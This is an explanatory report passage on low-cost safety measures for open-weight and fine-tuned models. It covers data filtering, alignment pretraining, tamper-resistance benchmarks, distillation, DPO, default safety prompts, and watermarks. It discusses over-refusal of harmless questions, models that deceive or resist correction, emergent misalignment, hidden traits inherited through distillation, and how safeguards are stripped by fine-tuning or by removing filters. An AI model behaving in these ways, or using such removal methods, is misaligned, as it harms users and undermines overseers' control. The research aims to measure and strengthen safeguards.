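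Whether it would still work in the fifth generation depends on its durability, meaning how much later training it survives.

### Careless users are easier to protect against

Suppose a safeguard fails after d steps of further training. (In each step, the training software processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly.) A malicious user who finds the safeguard still working can keep training, so a larger d makes removal slower but never impossible. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard and hope only to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult. A careless user isn't trying to remove the safeguard and stops once the model has learned the task, so the safeguard survives if learning the task takes fewer than d steps.

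The firm with 10,000 customer conversations would need 625 steps to go through them once, at 16 examples a step. A safeguard that lasted 300 steps would fail before the end if all data wore it down equally. But harmful examples usually wear a safeguard down much faster than harmless ones, so a d measured on harmful data is too pessimistic for an ordinary fine-tuner. Researchers need to test with harmless data too.

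### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can try to suppress dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it, which researchers call unlearning, but the effect doesn't last. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, describe research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. They consider filtering the pre-training data more robust, since later training can't revive knowledge the model never learned.

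In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed public test of filtering training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the filter. They wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. To avoid handling dangerous material, they measured that knowledge with questions about related but harmless biology.

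Their filter works in two stages. A simple program searches every document for terms typical of the subject and passes any document with fewer than two, which lets through about 92% of the pre-training data. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then reads the rest and rejects those it rates as too close to the subject. The strictest version skips this second check and drops everything the keyword search flagged. In the data for the last part of training, the second check kept nearly half of the flagged documents.

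O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the second stage used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. A small laboratory's bill could be higher, because the whole filtering run occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half. That is roughly 2,900 chip-hours, or about 14% of the 20,000 or so used to train a very similar model. The share may be so much larger because the keyword search runs on ordinary processors and leaves expensive chips idle. A laboratory could avoid much of this expense by renting cheaper machines for the search, or all of it by downloading a dataset that somebody else has filtered. Like most of the development tax that Leike described, the cost of filtering doesn't grow with the size of the model.

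The filter worked well and caused no visible loss of general ability. When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance on the biology questions. They did somewhat better when they saw all the options together, but multiple-choice tests can be misleading. Always picking the longest answer on the original version of this test scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

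O'Brien and colleagues first tested durability by deliberately retraining the filtered models on text about the missing subject. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. They don't claim that this would stop a determined attacker, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect suitable data to be harder to get, and note that the harmless dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

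In the second test, the one that matters for careless users, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on Wikipedia text with the same settings. The filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subject didn't change, but circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material, quickly stopped working.

This is direct evidence that a safeguard can survive ordinary fine-tuning, because Wikipedia text won't teach a model much specialised virology. A biotechnology firm that fine-tunes on its own research papers might unintentionally restore some of the missing knowledge, and neither test covers that case.

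### Where filtering falls short

Filtering can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when they could read it. Many people now connect models to a search tool, and such a model could look up what its developer removed. (O'Brien and colleagues point out that in such cases the person could usually run the search without the model's help.)

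Circuit breaking covered this gap, because models treated with it failed to answer even when given the summary. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, though no combination withstood every test. But circuit breaking fades under harmless fine-tuning, so a careless user would probably be left with only the filter.

The experiments also used small models that could not hold a conversation and were much less capable than others of their size. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. A developer might discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter had failed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering is durable when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but less durable when it removes a niche topic.

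Some dangerous skills are too useful to remove. Bengio and colleagues give the example of coding, which is commercially valuable and also helps people attack computer systems. A company trying to catch up with the leaders is unlikely to make its model worse at programming for safety, so filtering is most practical for subjects that few customers ask about.

Above all, filtering doesn't give a model good aims. A model that knows no virology can still deceive its users or resist correction. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which developers removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to mislead with hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model needs exact facts to help with a weapon, and that few documents contain them. A model doesn't need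 particular facts to be rude or agree to a harmful request, and it may need some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

A developer can try to influence a model's aims by adding training text instead of removing it. A base model that is told it is an AI assistant predicts how an AI assistant would behave, and much of its training text on the subject describes AI systems that go wrong. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether better examples would help.

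Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the text was artificial news articles, stories, lectures and research papers in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and makes the aligned choice. A second model was trained on documents in which the AI makes the misaligned choice. For a third, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI from the training data. Each model then answered two-option questions. One question asks an AI designing its successor whether to make it loyal to the developers' specification or to the AI's own goals.

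The figures below show how often the base models chose the misaligned option. The last column covers subjects that Tice and colleagues had written no documents about.

| Pre-training data | Subjects in the added documents | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

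Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. It also needed no filter, while the keyword filter discarded 9% of the pre-training data.

The effect survived post-training. Tice and colleagues trained all the models on the same set of about two million conversations, then on preferred answers. Under a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. Unexpectedly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, so researchers don't yet understand the mechanism well.

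This method suits developers with little money because they can apply it to a finished base model. Tice and colleagues trained one on another billion tokens, half of them from the added documents. After post-training, it chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. Judging by the compute their full runs used, the extra billion tokens would take fewer than 40 chip-hours. They have published the documents, so a small laboratory wouldn't have to write its own. The models trained on documents about aligned AI averaged 2 to 4 percentage points lower on tests of general ability.

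Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools, and these models were too weak for a harder test. The scores therefore measure the models' answers about what an AI system should do, and a more capable system might act differently.

### When later training conflicts with the added documents

Tice and colleagues also tested careless use by fine-tuning the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates of misaligned answers stayed roughly where post-training had left them. This may have been a gentle test, because some of the questions had already appeared in the models' pre-training data, but the fine-tuning was long.

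The added documents did not protect the models against flawed data. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all of them developed emergent misalignment. No version of the pre-training data was consistently better than the others.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that it takes little conflicting data to override a model's earlier training. They used an invented world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. Before fine-tuning, they trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, even when a different ship would be cheaper. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice.

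When Baines and colleagues made profit and the charter conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. It had kept the motive from the documents because nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted it. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed so that the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Those 164 examples contained at most 80,000 tokens, less than 0.05% of the number in the text about the charter.

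These findings are compatible because motives from pre-training can survive a lot of later training on unrelated tasks, but a few conflicting examples can override them. Many ordinary datasets will contain such examples. At the invented firm whose staff misled customers about refunds, the misleading conversations also made up 2% of the data.

A hurried developer who checked the model by asking about its principles could easily miss the change. In conversation, the model fine-tuned on the 164 examples discussed and endorsed the charter about as readily as the model that followed it.

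Baines and colleagues found other weaknesses. They fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven rules, so only the earlier documents covered the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the documents raised the rate only from 26% to 37%. In another Gemma model, the documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points when the researchers fine-tuned it on examples, but by only 8 when they used a form of reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

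A fictional shipping company is very different from a real assistant, and a preference for rules over profit is only a small part of alignment. Baines and colleagues also worked from public descriptions of the method and say that AI companies may implement it differently. But these results are a good reason not to rely on the documents alone.

### Training a model to resist modification

Upstream developers can also train a model so that later training does less damage. Some methods imitate the future fine-tuner. The developer repeatedly simulates a short piece of fine-tuning, which changes the weights θ by some amount Δ, and then adjusts the original weights to keep the result safe. Roughly speaking, the developer chooses θ to minimise

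L_useful(θ) + λ × L_harm(θ + Δ)

L_useful measures errors on ordinary tasks, L_harm measures harmful behaviour after the simulated fine-tuning, and λ sets the balance between them. However, Δ represents only the kinds of fine-tuning that the developer thought to simulate.

This may be one reason why so many claims of durability have not held up. According to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), papers that introduce a defence often report that it lasts for thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. When other researchers test the defences, even the best last only several hundred steps. The papers also use different tests and measures of harm, so a reader can't tell which defence is better. Some use weak tests, and a defence that holds at one learning rate may fail at another.

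Hossain and colleagues built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models, five of which were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They modified each model in nine ways, two of which used harmless data. For each combination, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful model without reducing its general knowledge by more than 10%. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1, with 1 the most harmful. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of modification, so none of the defences would stop a determined attacker.

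The results for harmless data are more encouraging. After harmless fine-tuning, the undefended Llama model had an average harm score of 0.35, while a version trained with CRL, a method that builds on circuit breaking, scored 0.26. After malicious modification, both scored 0.85. A safeguard that does nothing against an attacker can therefore still help an ordinary fine-tuner, here by reducing the harm score by about a quarter. Both scores for harmless data probably overstate the harm in typical use, because Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging settings and an ordinary fine-tuner would not.

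They also ran a milder attack of at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful data, which resembles a careless developer overlooking a few bad examples. A defence called Booster, which they tuned for each model, cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of the base version of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. This test was favourable to Booster because they tuned it against the same attack. Also, 64 steps would cover only about a tenth of the customer-service firm's data.

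Some of these defences reduce a model's general abilities far more than a commercial developer would accept. A version of Llama trained with TAR, one of the methods that simulate fine-tuning, was somewhat more resistant to the worst attacks. But before anyone had modified it, it scored only 0.18 on a test of general knowledge, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that make models refuse, so their results don't show how filtering would have done. Casper co-wrote both their paper and *Deep Ignorance*, so the evidence for filtering and the evidence against its rivals come partly from the same people. It would help if a team with no stake in either approach ran both through the same tests.

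### Do fast followers inherit a leader's alignment?

A developer that is behind can save time by training its model on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation. If distillation copied the leading model's alignment along with its abilities, careless developers would get some safety without extra work.

The most relevant experiment suggests that they shouldn't count on it. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained three small models (the students) to imitate larger models from the same families (the teachers). Teachers and students had all had safety training. The students learned from Dolly, the same set of harmless instructions that weakened refusals in earlier fine-tuning studies, and training minimised

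L = ½ L_answers + ½ L_teacher

L_answers is the student's error on Dolly's own answers. L_teacher measures how far the student's word-by-word predictions differ from the teacher's. The table shows how often the students complied with harmful requests in one benchmark, SORRY-Bench.

| Student | Before training | Dolly answers only, chat format | With a teacher, chat format | With a teacher, plain text |
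|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

Students trained with a safe teacher became about as compliant as those trained on the Dolly answers alone. On another benchmark, the Llama student did considerably worse with a teacher (40%, against 23% without one). A likely reason is that Dolly contains hardly any prompts the teacher would refuse, so the student's training includes few examples of the teacher's caution.

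The format mattered much more. For the last column, Budathoki and colleagues removed the markers that show a chat model who is speaking, then put them back for testing. This largely protected the students on SORRY-Bench, but on the other benchmark the Llama student's rate still rose from 12% to 30%. The students also improved less at following instructions. Leaving out the safety prompt during fine-tuning works on a similar principle.

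Followers seem to do better when they train for safety specifically. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the researchers pushed a teacher model into refusing nearly everything, including harmless requests. They designed the students' training to pass on the teacher's refusals of harmful requests, and the students did not pick up its habit of refusing harmless ones.

The choice of teacher matters too. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students' safety varied with the teacher whose reasoning they learned from, but did not rise in proportion to the teacher's size or ability.

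A real follower usually has its own base model, so results across model families are especially relevant. *ThinkSafe* (2026) had two small reasoning models write safety examples for each other. Examples from Qwen3-1.7B improved the safety score of a small DeepSeek model by 14.3 percentage points, but examples from the DeepSeek model lowered Qwen's reasoning score by 22.6 points. A company racing to match a leader's reasoning would not accept such a loss.

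Student models can also inherit traits that nobody intended to pass on. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work on subliminal learning, in which a student picked up a teacher's hidden traits from unrelated data. In principle this could spread good traits, but a follower could equally inherit a flaw that the leader hasn't noticed. Checking the training examples wouldn't reveal the flaw, because they look harmless.

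These experiments are only indirect evidence about companies. Budathoki and colleagues gave student models the teacher's full predictions, while a company that buys answers through an API often gets only the text. None of the experiments involved training a large model on answers from a leading closed one. Still, they suggest that if a company trains its model on a leading model's solutions to maths and coding problems, the model will mainly get better at maths and coding.

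### The upstream developer has to be careful

When the original developer builds in safety, fewer developers have to be careful, but each one's care matters more. If, hypothetically, 30% of derivative models were built on careful companies' models, their safeguards could protect at most that 30%, even if they were perfectly durable. Some publishers of popular open-weight models are the same fast followers that outside assessments rank low.

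Fine-tuners can't easily reward the companies that do this work. Developers publish so little about their filters that even a fine-tuner who cares has no good way to tell which of two base models has the better filter.

Downstream developers will notice if one model is less capable than another. A careful developer whose safeguards make its model worse may lose users to a less careful competitor, and then fewer derivative models inherit the safeguards. Filtering a narrow scientific field out of the training data seems to avoid this problem. A defence that more than halves a model's general knowledge score would protect almost nobody downstream, because almost nobody would use the model.

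## Do cheap default-on methods spread through open-source tools, and do they stay on?

Careless developers may never read a safety paper, but they do use free software to train and run models. If a safety measure in that software is on by default, they get it without deciding to adopt it, and it stays on unless they turn it off.

A default-on method works only if open-source tools adopt it and people leave it on. The best-known method to have spread this way is one for training models on preferences. The evidence on whether people leave safeguards on comes mainly from four that developers or datasets supplied by default, and most of it is discouraging.

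### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

OpenAI and Anthropic trained GPT-4 and Claude 2 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the developer first fine-tunes a base model on examples of good answers. The fine-tuned model then generates pairs of answers to many prompts, and people mark the answer they prefer in each pair.

In the second phase, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict those choices. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). Developers usually assume that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

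P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

In the third phase, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to maximise

average reward − β × D(new model, original model)

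D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of drift that some fine-tuning defences penalise. Without a penalty on drift, the assistant could move towards unusual answers that the reward model scores very inaccurately. The developer sets β to control how much drift to allow.

The third phase is hard for a small team. It usually involves four models: the assistant, a frozen copy of it, the reward model, and a model that estimates how well an unfinished answer will score. The assistant also has to keep generating new answers during training, which takes a lot of computing. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a poor reward model can greatly affect the result.

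### What direct preference optimisation removed

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the second and third phases into one. They started from a known result: the best solution to the trade-off between reward and drift is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π* is the same probability for the ideal model. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so it is very expensive to estimate. But rearranging the equation gives

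r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The formula for people's choices uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out. The developer can therefore skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the recorded pairs, by minimising

− log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)])

where π is the model in training, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Before training, both ratios are 1 and σ gives 50%. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer 20 times as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. The model's implied preference is then σ(0.1 × log 40), or about 59%. (A factor of 20 is less drastic than it sounds, because small changes in the probability of each word multiply over a long answer.) Training concentrates on the pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly.

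This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs only two models and a fixed file of comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective as RLHF in tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable in training.

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face soon showed how little it could cost. They fine-tuned Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model on conversations written by GPT-3.5, then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers rated by GPT-4. For each prompt, they treated the highest-rated answer as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected.

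Each training run took two to four hours on 16 chips, which would cost $64 to $128 at $2 per chip-hour, roughly the rate implied by Olmo 3's budget. The team hired nobody to compare answers, but it used GPT-4 ratings that someone else had already paid for. It still had to fine-tune the model on example answers first, because without that step the model learned nothing useful from the preferences.

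Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times larger and had gone through RLHF. Zephyr was much worse than commercial models at maths and coding. GPT-4 supplied the training preferences and also graded the test, so part of Zephyr's score may reflect how well it had learned to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

### Simplicity or usefulness?

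There seems to be no reliable public count of DPO users. Downloads of a training library wouldn't provide one, because people also use the same library for ordinary fine-tuning, and automated systems can download it repeatedly. A download for an experiment abandoned after an hour also counts as much as one for a product that thousands of people use.

The models that Tunstall and colleagues chose to compare in October 2023 give a rough picture of which training methods developers were using. All three closed models in their main table, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had gone through RLHF. Of the ten open model families, seven had only learned to imitate example answers. Of the other three, Meta's had been trained with human feedback, another with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and Zephyr with DPO. The DPO paper had appeared five months earlier, and Hugging Face's training library TRL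 already included a DPO trainer.

Most of the open teams in the table stopped at imitation, even though InstructGPT had already shown that people could prefer a small model trained with RLHF to a base model a hundred times its size. This suggests that usefulness alone doesn't drive adoption, and that the teams found the rest of RLHF too difficult or expensive. DPO made the same objective much easier to pursue, so its release is about the closest thing we have to a historical test of whether simplicity drives adoption. It would be a better test if somebody had counted how many teams trained on preferences before and after DPO.

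Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because other simple measures have not spread as well. Writing "made with AI" into an image file's metadata, the hidden text fields that record details such as the date and camera, is far easier than training with DPO, but only 12 of the 50 image generators in a survey discussed below did it. The Zephyr team could also have used DPO to teach refusals just as easily, but chose to train only for helpfulness.

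The most likely explanation is that developers wanted preference training because it made their products better, and DPO let more of them do it. DPO's spread is therefore weak evidence that developers would adopt a safety technique that is easy to apply but doesn't improve the product in ways customers would notice.

### Safeguards that get in the user's way

Stability AI publicly released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a filter for explicit pictures, usually called the safety checker. The developers had added the filter three days earlier and had not documented it, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out how it operated from the code. Hugging Face included the same checker in Diffusers, its free library for running image generators.

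The checker converts each finished picture into a list of numbers using CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same mathematical space. It compares this list with 17 stored lists, each representing an unwanted concept, and blacks out the picture if its similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold. The checker is stricter when a picture resembles any of three further concepts, all depictions of children.

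The checker sometimes blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues requested pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. The checker screened only for sexual content, not for violence or gore.

The developers had published the 17 concepts only as numbers, to limit users' exposure to explicit material. Someone who kept getting black pictures couldn't easily find out which concept was responsible. But they could remove the checker, because it was a separate step in public code and ran after the model. Nobody seems to have counted how many people did so or asked them why. The case is good evidence of the trouble the checker caused users, but not of how long it stayed on.

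The record is much clearer for Llama 2, the family of open-weight models that Meta released in July 2023. Meta supplied a default system prompt for the chat versions. According to a copy of the model on Hugging Face, the prompt included instructions to be as helpful as possible "while being safe" and to avoid harmful, unethical or toxic content.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured the side effects with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process or where to buy a can of coke. It counted both full refusals and partial ones, in which a model refuses and then answers anyway.

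| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with the default prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, without it | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no safety prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

With the prompt on, Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Röttger and colleagues picked questions likely to cause refusals, so ordinary users would have met fewer of them. But the blog post *Llama We Doing This Again* called the claimed false refusal rate of 0.05% "clearly very false".

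Meta itself turned the default off. In a notice on the *Llama 2* code page, it said that users had complained about false refusals and recommended no longer using the prompt by default. It kept the prompt as an example for anyone who wanted to experiment. Röttger and colleagues, whose early results were among the criticisms, reported the change by the end of the year. If a third-party copy of Meta's Llama 4 documentation, *Suggested System Prompt*, is accurate, Meta later suggested a prompt with nearly the opposite purpose, which was to reduce false refusals and preachy language.

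Mistral had released its model without a safety prompt, and the model complied with even the most unsafe requests in the test. After Röttger and colleagues shared their results, Mistral described the model as intentionally unmoderated and offered an optional safety prompt. Adding the prompt reduced unsafe answers but caused some of the same problems as Meta's prompt.

GPT-4's results suggest that a safeguard doesn't have to be this annoying. It refused all but one of 200 unsafe requests and still fully answered over 90% of the harmless ones. But OpenAI had trained it extensively, while Meta's and Mistral's prompts were a few sentences that anyone could paste in. A measure can be easy for developers to adopt because it is crude, but that crudeness then causes problems for users.

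Without the prompt, Llama 2 still refused 14% of the harmless questions outright, presumably because of safety training in its weights, which users couldn't remove by deleting a line of text. The missing prompt mattered more for developers who fine-tuned the model. Restoring a safety prompt after fine-tuning is one of the easiest ways to recover lost refusals, and these developers no longer got one automatically.

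### A safeguard that lowers a score

Zephyr's training data already contained some caution because ChatGPT had written the conversations. Tunstall and colleagues first trained a version of the model that often began its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They then filtered the 1.47 million conversations down to about 200,000, partly to fix capitalisation and partly to focus on helpfulness and remove such replies.

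Hugging Face reports in the model card for *zephyr-7b-beta* that removing the data's "in-built alignment" raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful. The card also warns that the model is likely to produce problematic text if asked to. It doesn't include a figure for how much of the improvement came from the removal, so it is hard to say how much worse the model would have performed had the alignment been kept.

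The team, which calls itself H4 for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy", knew it was leaving safety out. Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they had not considered safety, and that making suitable safety data by distillation was harder and a subject for future work. MT-Bench rewards helpful answers and gives no credit for refusing a dangerous request, so a team competing on it has a reason to remove anything that makes a model less likely to answer.

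Zephyr's developers also published the filtered datasets, the code and a tutorial, so their filtering became the default for anyone who copied them. A developer who follows the recipe exactly gets a less cautious model than the original data would have produced. The warning about how to use the model may not spread as reliably as the recipe. Replicate's *zephyr 7b beta* page limits the model to education and research, but Hugging Face's own card does not include this restriction, and its licence permits commercial use.

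### Marks that disappear between the model and the user

Watermarks show that an image came from an AI system. They can be visible, such as a logo in a corner, or machine-readable, such as a pattern hidden in the pixels or a label in the metadata. For *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) generated at least two images with each of 50 widely used systems and checked the files for watermarks.

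They found machine-readable marks in images from 19 systems, or 38%. The share depended heavily on who ran the model.

| Type of system | Tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| A company running its own model | 10 | 8 |
| An app using another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 |
| Models and demonstrations hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Apps that don't disclose whose model they use | 15 | 3 |

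Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux models, build an invisible watermark into some of their software. Outside the first group, 18 systems openly used a Stable Diffusion or Flux model, or a version of one. Rijsbosch and colleagues detected the watermark in only three of them, and only in some images. The five most downloaded image models with a built-in demonstration on Hugging Face produced no marked images there, so download counts would have been a very poor guide to the watermark's reach.

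These providers probably didn't all decide to remove the watermark. Most watermarking happens after the model has made the image, in the surrounding code, so a host that runs the same weights with its own code can lose the watermark without noticing. Conversely, six systems carried an invisible watermark that their providers hadn't disclosed. These providers may have inherited it as a default without knowing.

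Metadata can also disappear later, because social media platforms often strip it from images automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. Six of the systems relied on metadata alone.

People know about visible marks and often dislike them. Only nine systems added one, and five of those let users remove it. Two of the five offered a setting for this, and the other three used removal to sell subscriptions. Rijsbosch and colleagues think that providers avoid visible marks because they affect users' experience, not because they are expensive or technically difficult to add.

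The companies that did mark their images may have had their own reasons. Many run search engines or social networks and don't want these to fill up with unlabelled AI images. Developers also want to keep such images out of their training data, since they can make later models worse.

The researchers probably missed some marks, because a provider can use a secret method and some of the ways they saved images may have removed metadata. They also ran their tests before the EU's AI Act required machine-readable marks, so the survey mostly shows what providers did voluntarily. That requirement was due to apply from August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It applies to whoever offers the finished app, not to the developer of the model. Rijsbosch and colleagues worry that this burdens small app makers with a job that the few large model developers could do better.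 If those developers built in marks that were hard to remove, an app maker would have to make an effort to get rid of them.

Open weights limit how well default-on watermarking can work. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, fine-tuning or editing can remove a watermark built into the weights, and someone running the model on their own computer can leave out the watermarking software.

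### What today's tools offer

TRL, Axolotl, Unsloth and LLaMA-Factory are free libraries that fine-tune a model once the user supplies the model, some data and a few settings. A safety default could fit naturally into this process. For instance, a library could mix a few per cent of safety examples into every dataset unless the user declined, or compare refusal rates before and after training and print a warning if the rate fell.

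There seems to be no published evidence that any of these libraries has a safety default, or that users keep one on. Zephyr shows that a good preference trainer isn't enough. TRL's DPO trainer trains on whatever comparisons the user provides, and it works just as well if none of them includes a refusal. Inoculation prompting would be harder to automate, because somebody has to know what is wrong with the data.

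Guard models, which screen requests and replies, are easier to make available than to get developers to use. When Meta withdrew Llama 2's safety prompt, it advised developers to keep using safety classifiers, according to a copy of its update notes on the Chinese platform OpenI. But it only said developers "can also deploy" them, and the example code was in a separate repository. A careless developer who got the downloaded model working had no reason to look there, whereas Stable Diffusion's checker, despite its faults, ran by default.

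The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites a developer that released a safety classifier with its model as an example of good practice. A library could go further and load the classifier whenever it loads the model. Every request would then need extra computing, and if the classifier blocked harmless questions as often as Llama 2's prompt did, it would probably be dropped as a default too.

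Free testing tools avoid this problem because a test doesn't change the model. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs the tests a developer selects and records the results. Petri, from Anthropic, has one AI model hold probing conversations with another while a third grades them. XSTest is a simpler set of 450 one-sentence questions, including the 200 unsafe ones. The firm with the customer-service model could run all 450 on its fine-tuned version in minutes, but a person reading and grading one answer a minute would need seven and a half hours.

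Users have little reason to switch off a test, but a hurried developer may never run it. XSTest may have done most of its good by influencing the companies that make models. Its results helped persuade Meta to change a default, which made its model more permissive, and Mistral to offer an option that lets cautious developers make their models stricter.

### When a default stays on

A simple calculation shows why false alarms matter so much. Suppose a safeguard spoils a share f of a user's requests, each costing c minutes, and it takes s minutes to find out how to switch it off. A user who gets no benefit from the safeguard gains by switching it off once the number of requests n is large enough that

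n × f × c > s

If a false refusal wastes one minute and switching off the default takes ten, the time saved depends on how often false refusals happen. At the 38% rate that Röttger and colleagues measured across all 250 of their harmless questions, switching it off saves the user time after 27 requests. At the claimed rate of 0.05%, it takes 20,000 requests. Most hobbyists will never send that many, but a busy company could in a day. A default can therefore stay on among casual users and still disappear from the products that serve the most people.

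If the safeguard is worth b minutes per request to the user, the condition becomes n × (f × c − b) > s, which never holds when b is at least f × c. That case fits the image companies that mark their output to protect their own platforms. A law can raise s by adding the risk of a fine. Meta reduced s to zero for everyone when it changed the official default, and anyone who uploads a model without its safeguard can do the same for everyone who downloads it.

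Developers and platforms, as well as users, have to keep a default on. An image may pass through a model developer, a host, an app and a social network before anyone sees it. If each keeps the mark 80% of the time, independently of the others, it survives all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). This favours safeguards built into the model's weights, provided fine-tuning doesn't remove them.

Of these three conditions, the evidence is strongest for the claim that burdensome defaults don't last, because Meta and the Zephyr team both gave their reasons in writing. The watermark survey supports the other two less directly. Eight of the 10 companies that ran their own models marked images, compared with 11 of the 40 others, as we would expect if self-interest or a short chain helps. But these companies also tend to be larger and richer, so we can't tell from the survey which of these factors explains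 the difference.

There are also few cases, and they may not be typical. A default that refuses harmless questions about cans of coke is more likely to be written about than one that works for years without trouble. The text models date from 2023, and newer safeguards may make fewer mistakes. None of the evidence comes from a small firm using a fine-tuning library, which is the most relevant setting.

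The maintainers of such a library could fill much of this gap with an experiment. They could turn on safety-data mixing for a random half of new projects, offer it as an option to the other half, and ask users for permission to record their settings. After a few months, they would know how many people in each group were still using it. They would also have to test the finished models to learn whether the default made them safer.

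## Can cheap safety techniques lead developers to take more risk?

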